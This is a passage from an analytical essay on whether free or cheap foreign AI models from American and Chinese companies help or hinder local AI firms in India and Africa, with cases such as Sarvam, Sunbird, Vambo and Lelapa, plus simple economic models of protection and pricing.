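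Moslem and colleagues then made the model smaller. The part of NLLB that writes the translation has 12 layers, which process the text one after another. They tested the model with each layer removed on its own, measured how much worse the translations became, and permanently dropped the layer that mattered least. They repeated this until they had dropped four layers, then trained the model again to restore translation quality.

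On average, AfriNLLB scored slightly better than the original model. Its BLEU score was 24.2 from English, compared with 22.7, and 34.1 into English, compared with 33.8. Removing the layers cut translation time by about a fifth. Storing the model's numbers less precisely brought the total saving to 57%, though the same method could have been applied to the original model. The averages include Arabic, French, Spanish and Portuguese. They come from FLORES-200, so the critique's doubts about that test also apply to them. Quality was much lower from French into Wolof and Lingala, with an average score of 10.1. Large language models now do far better than they did in 2022 in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba, but a model that runs on modest equipment remains useful where money or internet access is limited.

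Such research projects show that NLLB has helped some African developers, but Meta's licence forbids commercial use, so Lesan could not improve NLLB and sell the result. The same restriction stops other companies from selling NLLB's translations in competition with Lesan, though Meta can use the model in its own products. Universities therefore get most of the benefit under this licence, while start-ups are left with the publicity problem.

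Researchers can also come to depend on Meta for data, models and tests at once. *The African Languages Lab* (Wang, Ajibola and colleagues, 2025) describes a project, based mostly at American universities, that gathers translations from volunteers through its own app. The project combined these translations with Meta's NLLB sentence pairs and other public collections, used them to train one of Meta's small Llama language models, and tested the result on Meta's FLORES-200 benchmark. The training made real progress, raising the model's BLEU score by an average of 15 points across 31 African languages.

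Hadgu describes this as a cycle in which large companies set the standard, local researchers feel they have to release their data, and the companies train on it. Meta has since built a successor, *Omnilingual MT*, for 1,600 languages, along with a test collection that its researchers wrote from scratch. Hadgu wants African language start-ups and organisations to form a federation instead. Its members could share the cost of a test in their own languages, and would probably have to keep the test sentences private to stop anyone from training on them.

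## Local AI firms facing free and foreign models

Hadgu and Azunre could not show that they had lost investors because of Meta's free model. The same worry can be tested on a larger scale in India, where three American companies began offering their paid AI subscriptions for free in 2025. Some developers in Africa build their own products on cheap foreign models, so a model that takes customers from one local firm can also make another firm possible.

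### Rivals and ingredients

A foreign AI product is a rival to a local one if customers would use one instead of the other. A customer chooses the local product if:

value of the local product − its price > value of the foreign product − its price

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an Indian chatbot has to charge 200 rupees a month to cover its costs. If the foreign chatbot charges the same, slightly better Marathi is enough for the Indian one to win Marathi speakers. If the foreign chatbot is free, the better Marathi has to be worth more than 200 rupees a month to them, so the Indian company can lose these customers even if its product is as good as before.

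A foreign model is an ingredient if a local firm builds on it, as Penda Health did for AI Consult. The firm's profit on each customer is:

profit = price − cost of the model − other costs

If a farm-advice app charges each customer Rs 50 a month and spends Rs 30 of that on a foreign model and Rs 15 on everything else, it makes Rs 5 per customer. If the model's price falls to Rs 10, the app can make Rs 25 or charge farmers less. If the price rises to Rs 40, the app loses Rs 5 on every customer.

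A company that supplies a start-up's AI model can also compete with it. Outlook Business' *OpenAI, Google & Perplexity’s Entry Puts India’s Tech Sovereignty at Risk* cites experiments in which general models, given an industry's data and suitable prompts, did about as well as specialist ones. If a start-up sells an insurance assistant, insurers may be able to get much the same help from ChatGPT. The start-up is safer if it also has something the model's maker lacks, such as local data or staff who visit the customer.

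It also matters why the foreign product is cheap. If it costs less to make, buyers benefit for as long as that cost advantage lasts. If the company sells below cost, it has to recover the loss, perhaps by turning free users into paying ones, as software companies often do. In predatory pricing, a company drives its rivals out and then charges more, which works only if new rivals cannot easily enter afterwards.

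### Protecting a young industry

Alexander Hamilton, the first US treasury secretary, and the German economist Friedrich List argued that a country should sometimes shelter a new industry from imports. Firms learn by producing, so a newcomer's costs start high and fall with experience. If established foreign firms take all the customers, the newcomer never gets that experience, even if it would eventually have matched them.

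Economists usually set two conditions for protecting a young industry, named after John Stuart Mill and Charles Bastable. Mill's condition is that the industry must eventually survive without help. Bastable's is that the later gains must exceed the cost of the protection, with gains counting for less the later they arrive. Suppose protection costs a country $10 million a year until the industry matures, and the industry brings in $8 million every year afterwards. At a discount rate of 10%, five years of protection cost $38 million in today's money and the gains are worth $50 million. If the industry takes ten years to mature, the protection costs $61 million and the gains are worth only $31 million.

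The American economist Robert Baldwin objected in 1969 that a firm that expects to profit later can raise money from investors to cover its early losses, so it may not need government help. Public help makes more sense if investors are unwilling to lend or if much of the benefit goes to other firms. Both are plausible in AI. Engineers take what they have learned to their next employer, and one firm's published Yoruba recordings can help every other firm that works on the language.

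The historical record on protecting local firms from foreign competition is mixed. Réka Juhász found in 2018 that the parts of France where the Napoleonic Wars cut off more British competition built more mechanised cotton-spinning capacity, and that the advantage lasted. Brazil reserved its small-computer market for Brazilian firms until the early 1990s. Eduardo Luzio and Shane Greenstein found in 1995 that Brazilian computers had improved quickly but never caught up with foreign ones on price and performance.

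Brazil's experience is the more worrying precedent for AI, because foreign models are also improving fast. To catch up, a protected firm has to learn faster than its foreign rivals. Protection also hurts firms that build on foreign models. A tax on foreign models would help an Indian model-maker but raise costs for the farm-advice app, just as a tax on imported yarn would have hurt India's hand weavers. Subsidies and government purchases avoid that problem, but taxpayers pay for them, and the firms that benefit have an incentive to lobby for more.

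### A free year of ChatGPT

The free offers in India began in mid-2025, when the phone company Airtel gave its customers a year of Perplexity Pro, the paid version of an American AI search engine. Open Magazine's *AI with Benefits* suggests that Airtel's rival Jio, part of the Reliance group, had to match the offer. Jio did so with Google AI Pro, a paid plan for Google's Gemini models. OpenAI made its offer directly to users.

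| Subscription | Who could get it | Free period | Usual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Pro | Airtel customers | 12 months | about Rs 17,000 a year |
| Google AI Pro | Jio customers with unlimited 5G, starting with ages 18 to 25 | 18 months | Rs 1,950 a month |
| ChatGPT Go | users in India | 12 months | Rs 399 a month |

At those prices, the Google offer was worth about Rs 35,000 and the ChatGPT one about Rs 4,800. According to a column in Business Standard, 390 million people could claim Perplexity Pro. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Perplexity Premium Plans Go Free In India* reported that by December 2025 India accounted for more than a third of Perplexity's daily users worldwide, up from 7% a year earlier.

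Many people took the subscription but didn't use it much. In November 2025, about 46% of ChatGPT's monthly users in India opened it on a given day, compared with 20% for Perplexity and 14% for Google's Gemini. Perplexity later began asking Airtel customers for a payment card. An analyst in Business Today's *From free for a year to card on file* (2026) thought this would separate casual users from those willing to pay.

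The first free years of ChatGPT Go ended in November 2026. The subscription now renews at Rs 399 a month unless the user cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). Some people who tried to cancel in August were offered three months at Rs 99 a month, Kanchwala reported in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*. The offer could appear after a user complained about the price and named Gemini as the alternative. This suggests that OpenAI still has rivals and cannot charge whatever it likes, though the rival in this case was also American.

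### "Dumping" and the competition authority

The best-known complaint comes from Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company that builds models for 22 Indian languages. In Business Today's *Sarvam AI's Vivek Raghavan says Big Tech dumping free models* (2026), he says that spending billions on a product and then giving it away would count as dumping in any other industry. He says a start-up like his struggles greatly to compete for consumers, and he wants the government to be a "buyer of first resort" for Indian models.

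Raghavan is seeking business for his own company, but his claim about consumers is sound, since few people will pay for an Indian chatbot when a year of ChatGPT Go is free. The word "dumping" is less helpful. International anti-dumping rules cover goods, not online services, so competition law is the likelier remedy.

Indian law forbids a dominant company from selling below cost to reduce competition or eliminate competitors. Airtel complained under this rule after Jio entered the phone market in September 2016 with free calls and data, but the Competition Commission of India dismissed the complaint in 2017 because Jio, as a newcomer, was not dominant. Bhatia and Palepu, in *Reliance Jio*, argued that Jio's behaviour was predatory even if the law might not treat its prices that way. Perplexity could also argue today that it is not dominant, but OpenAI would find that harder to argue for ChatGPT.

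*Material influence in the age of AI* (2026), a legal analysis from the Indian law university NLIU, finds little danger in the Airtel deal for now. It argues that nobody has to accept the subscription, that people can use several AI services at once, and that ChatGPT, Gemini and Bing remain available as substitutes. This is a reasonable answer to whether Indian users have a choice, but it does not answer Raghavan, because all the substitutes it names are American.

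The CCI has not condemned the free offers. It published its *Market Study on Artificial Intelligence and Competition* in October 2025, before the Jio and ChatGPT offers began. According to Rediff's *CCI Market Study*, 22% of the AI start-ups surveyed saw a possibility of predatory pricing, but the question was apparently about predatory pricing that AI makes easier, not about free AI products. In March 2026 the commission's chairperson, Ravneet Kaur, signalled that it was ready to act against unfair practices in AI, according to Business World's *CCI Monitoring AI Platforms For Market Dominance, Unfair Competition* (2026).

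Critics think the commission should look beyond consumer subscriptions. According to an article on the competition-policy site ProMarket, there are signs that large technology companies also discount heavily when they sell models to other businesses, which can keep start-ups from competing.

Such discounts have a different effect from free subscriptions. A start-up cannot build its own app on a free ChatGPT subscription, which is a finished product for one person. The app needs access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Companies normally charge for this access by the token. Free subscriptions can therefore hurt Indian chatbots without helping Indian app developers. Cheap API access helps those developers but hurts Indian companies that sell models.

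### Sarvam after the free offers

Sarvam has grown quickly since the offers began. Its revenue rose from Rs 15 million in the year ending March 2025 to Rs 451 million the following year, according to *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). In June 2026 it raised $234 million, including $150 million from the Indian technology company HCLTech, as CNA reports in *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026). The American chip-maker Nvidia then added $75 million. The round was nearly eight times the total Sarvam had raised before it.

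These figures show that an Indian model-maker can raise money despite free foreign AI, contrary to the simplest version of the complaint. They fit Raghavan's narrower claim well, because the customers Dhruvaraj mentions are not individuals paying for a chatbot. Sarvam's software runs voice services for Aadhaar, the national identity system, and the insurer SBI Life is introducing it for 80 million customers. Indian consumers spent about Rs 1.13 billion on ChatGPT from April to June 2026, two and a half times Sarvam's revenue for a whole year.

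Sarvam is also unusual. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* reports that the government chose it in April 2025 to build a large multilingual model, under a programme that had secured access to 19,000 AI chips. This subsidises a young industry while leaving Indian app developers free to use foreign models. The foreign offers may have helped Sarvam raise money by making politicians and investors more anxious about dependence. Smaller firms that had neither public support nor $300 million are the most likely to have suffered.

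In November 2026 Sarvam itself began selling access to foreign models through a new service, Token Factory. Businesses can use Google's Gemma and Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM alongside Sarvam's own, all running on chips in India. That week Raghavan warned against dependence on foreign models, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). The sale of access to Chinese models drew criticism online, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026). The government replied that Sarvam had not misused government aid, and Sarvam said the service runs on chips bought with private money, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026).

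The charge of hypocrisy is only partly fair. The models are all open-weight, so Sarvam can download and run them without sending customers' data abroad, and their makers cannot switch off Sarvam's copies. But Sarvam still depends on Chinese and American companies for new versions. Token Factory also makes it easy to switch models because, according to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026), it accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so a developer only has to change the address and choose a model. This gives Indian app developers some protection against price rises, but it also lets them quickly drop Sarvam's own model for DeepSeek.

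### Sunflower, a Ugandan product on a Chinese model

Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit led by Ernest Mwebaze, makes Sunflower, which gives Ugandan farmers weather forecasts and crop advice in more than 30 local languages. Sunflower is built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026) reports that the developers also tested models from Meta and Google, and chose Qwen because it understood Ugandan languages better.

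Sunflower's language data, further training and knowledge of what farmers ask are local. Its general ability to read and write, which would have cost far more to create, comes from Alibaba's Qwen model. Sunbird can keep using its copy whatever Alibaba does, but if Alibaba stopped releasing open models, Sunflower would gradually fall behind and Sunbird would have to repeat its training on another company's model. A rise in the price of chips or cloud computing would hurt Sunbird sooner, because it pays for computing every time a farmer asks a question.

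Sunflower also inherited some of Qwen's political bias. It gave answers favourable to Beijing about China's political system and avoided some sensitive questions, so the developers used a Google model for another project. The bias matters little to a farmer asking about maize, but it would matter more to a school or newspaper that used the same model. It illustrates Birhane's point that tools carry their makers' values, though the maker here is Chinese rather than Western. The developers' use of a Google model also suggests that they are not locked in to one supplier.

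Other African companies mix suppliers. Curacel, a Nigerian insurance platform, uses the Chinese model GLM to write code, extract data from documents and answer some customers, and keeps Western models for complex or sensitive work. In Kenya, some organisations use Chinese models to digitise legal archives for a fraction of what the main American suppliers charge. A bank that runs such a model on its own servers can also keep customers' records on site, though it then depends on its chip supplier.

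China encourages the use of its AI models in Africa with training, technical help and sometimes free computing. Lexi Novitske of the investment firm Norrsken22 says in McLeod (2026), *Africa's start-ups are building on Chinese AI*, that African start-ups are turning to Chinese models as private American capital leaves the continent. If she is right, start-ups choose these models more to save money than because of Beijing's diplomacy.

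### Vambo AI and Lelapa AI, which build their own

In October 2026 the South African start-up Vambo AI released MORENA, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch on 12 African languages, English and French. Co-founder Isheanesu Misi says in allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026) that MORENA is the largest open African model built this way, and that it beats a Google model eight times its size at modelling African text.

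Modelling text means predicting what comes next, and a model can do this well but still answer a farmer's question poorly. Vambo recommends that developers train MORENA further before using it. The comparison is still encouraging, because a small model that can already handle Shona or Setswana should be cheaper to adapt and run than a large one that barely can.

Misi says MORENA shows that such a project does not need a billion-dollar budget. A rough calculation supports him. The number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model is approximately:

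operations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

If Vambo trained MORENA on 100 billion tokens, which is a guess, the training took about 9 × 10²⁰ operations. One Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so it would need about 625 hours. Renting the chip for that long at $3 an hour would cost less than $2,000. Failed attempts would multiply that cost, but salaries and collecting text probably cost much more than the chips.

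No foreign company can withdraw MORENA or raise its price. But Vambo still needs foreign-made chips to train MORENA's successor, and catching up with the big laboratories would cost far more. Training a model with a hundred times as many parameters on a hundred times as much text takes 10,000 times as many operations.

Lelapa AI, also South African, sells mainly to businesses. Its product Vulavula transcribes call-centre conversations in languages such as Zulu and translates them into English, so that a bank can search and analyse them. In *Lelapa AI eyes faster, ambitious growth* (Mzekandaba, 2026), chief executive Pelonomi Moiloa says Lelapa's translation models needed 60% less computing and 60% less data than developers normally use just to adapt an existing model to a new language.

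Moiloa says her foreign competitors' models have got better at some local languages in the four years since Lelapa started. She thinks the value lies less in the models than in what customers do with them, and that many businesses still don't know how to use AI to raise revenue or cut costs. If she is right, a better Zulu model from Google would hurt Lelapa less than it might seem, because a bank would still need someone to connect the model to its call centre, and Lelapa could do that using Google's model.

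Some of Lelapa's money comes from abroad, and its early investors included Mozilla Ventures and Google's AI chief. Bonaventure Dossou, a researcher at Lelapa, thinks African start-ups should rely less on foreign suppliers. In *Interview with Bonaventure Dossou*, he says Big Tech has had a mixed effect on them. He recalls the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive and most of the staff threatened to leave, and points out that the many small businesses that had built on OpenAI's software could have lost a lot.

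OpenAI survived, and such a business would be at less risk now because it has more suppliers to choose from. A company that only sends requests to an API, as Penda Health does, can switch models quickly, though it has to check the new model's answers.

### Money and chips

African AI firms raise far less than Sarvam. Ocular AI, founded by two Zimbabweans, raised $2 million in October 2026 (Whitehead, *Zimbabwean Founders Raise $2m for Ocular AI*, 2026). South Africa's Verascient raised $1.2 million in August (Bwire, *SA’s Verascient Raises $1.2M to Build an OS for AI Businesses*, 2026). AethexAI, which makes voice software for African phone networks but is based in Britain, raised $3 million in June (Whitehead, *AethexAI Raises $3 Million to Build Voice AI*, 2026). Together, the three deals equal about a fiftieth of Sarvam's latest round. They are not a total for the continent, but none would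 pay for a model like Sarvam's, which Raghavan says cost $25 million to $30 million to develop.

Ocular sells voice recordings to the leading AI laboratories abroad. This foreign demand supports a local business, though not one that makes AI products. Its recordings resemble the cash crops in Barrett's comparison, and selling them may be helping the foreign laboratories improve at the languages Lelapa's products handle.

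Computing power is also scarce. The pan-African company Cassava Technologies announced in 2025 that it would install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa, then expand to 12,000 across five countries over several years. Sarvam alone has about 2,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and wants 10,000. The shortage matters most to companies that want to train large models, and less to Vambo, whose model is small, or Curacel, which can pay to use models running on other companies' chips.

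The shortage of chips and money makes it hard to blame imports for the lack of large African models. A company in Lagos that wanted to train a rival to GPT-6 would lack both even if OpenAI had never sold anything in Nigeria. The 90% foreign share of Nigeria's software market was likewise not clear evidence that imports had held back local products.

### Grants, credits and accelerators

Google and Meta also fund some of the firms that might compete with them. In July 2025 Google announced $37 million for AI in Africa, including $3 million for the research network Masakhane. Google's accelerator gives start-ups advice and up to $350,000 in Google Cloud credits, without taking shares in them. Fifteen start-ups from eight countries, apparently including Vambo AI, finished the programme in June 2026, and 60% of them were already profitable, according to Whitehead's *Fifteen African AI Startups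 Graduate From Google for Startups Accelerator* (2026).

Google presumably picks promising companies, which might have been just as profitable without the accelerator, so their profits do not show that it works. A fair test would compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a place, as economists did with M-Shwari's borrowers.

This kind of help can also tie a start-up to one supplier. Cloud credits work much like a free year of ChatGPT. The start-up builds its product on Google's system while it is free, and has to pay or move when the credits run out. Moving is fairly easy if the product is an open-weight model that runs on any modern chip, but harder if the start-up has stored years of data with Google and used tools that exist only there. In 2025 Meta launched an accelerator in Nigeria, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa for start-ups building on its Llama models, which ties the help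 to one supplier's model from the beginning. Sunbird was free to test Llama against Qwen and choose Qwen, a choice that would have been more expensive for a start-up with Meta's money.

Even so, a start-up with no other source of computing is usually better off with the credits than without them. The danger is greater for the sector than for any one firm. If most African developers learn on the same two or three platforms, an African cloud company will struggle to find customers. Kwet feared the same for South African software when Microsoft supplied the schools.

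### How to measure obstruction

None of these cases shows what would have happened without the import. Researchers could get closer by counting how many local firms start and close each year, how much they raise and what they charge, before and after a foreign launch. They would then compare firms that face the new product with similar firms that don't:

effect = (change among exposed firms) − (change among unexposed firms)

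Suppose India had 20 new consumer-chatbot companies in the year before the free offers and 8 in the year after, while the number of new companies selling AI to hospitals fell from 20 to 16. The estimated effect of the free offers is −12 − (−4) = −8 companies. Without the comparison, a researcher would attribute the whole drop of 12 to the free offers, including the part caused by investors growing warier of all AI start-ups.

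The estimate of eight would be too high if founders who gave up on chatbots started hospital companies instead, because the free offers would then have added firms to the comparison group. Counting new firms also misses companies like Sarvam that stay in business but move from consumer products to government contracts. For an open-weight model such as Qwen, researchers would have to count firms that sell models separately from firms that build on them, because the same release could reduce the number of sellers and increase the number of builders.

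India's phone market shows how long customers can benefit from a free service before prices rise. Jio's free service began in 2016. By 2019 Vodafone and Idea had merged, and Aircel and Reliance Communications were in insolvency proceedings, though heavy debts were partly to blame. Phone users had three years of very cheap data before the surviving companies raised their prices together in December 2019, so a study that ended in 2018 would have found only the benefit to customers.

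The AI offers are still at that early stage. The first of Jio's free Google subscriptions run out around April 2027, and until then it won't be possible to compare what Indians pay for the three services with what they paid before. Meanwhile, new African firms keep appearing. Saigen, a South African speech company whose market overlaps with Lelapa's, won new backing in November 2026 to build customer-service software that follows people as they switch languages, according to *SA speech AI company lands backing* (Bannier, 2026). Investors evidently still see room for a local product there, but they decide on each investment separately, and nobody publishes a list of the ones they turned down.
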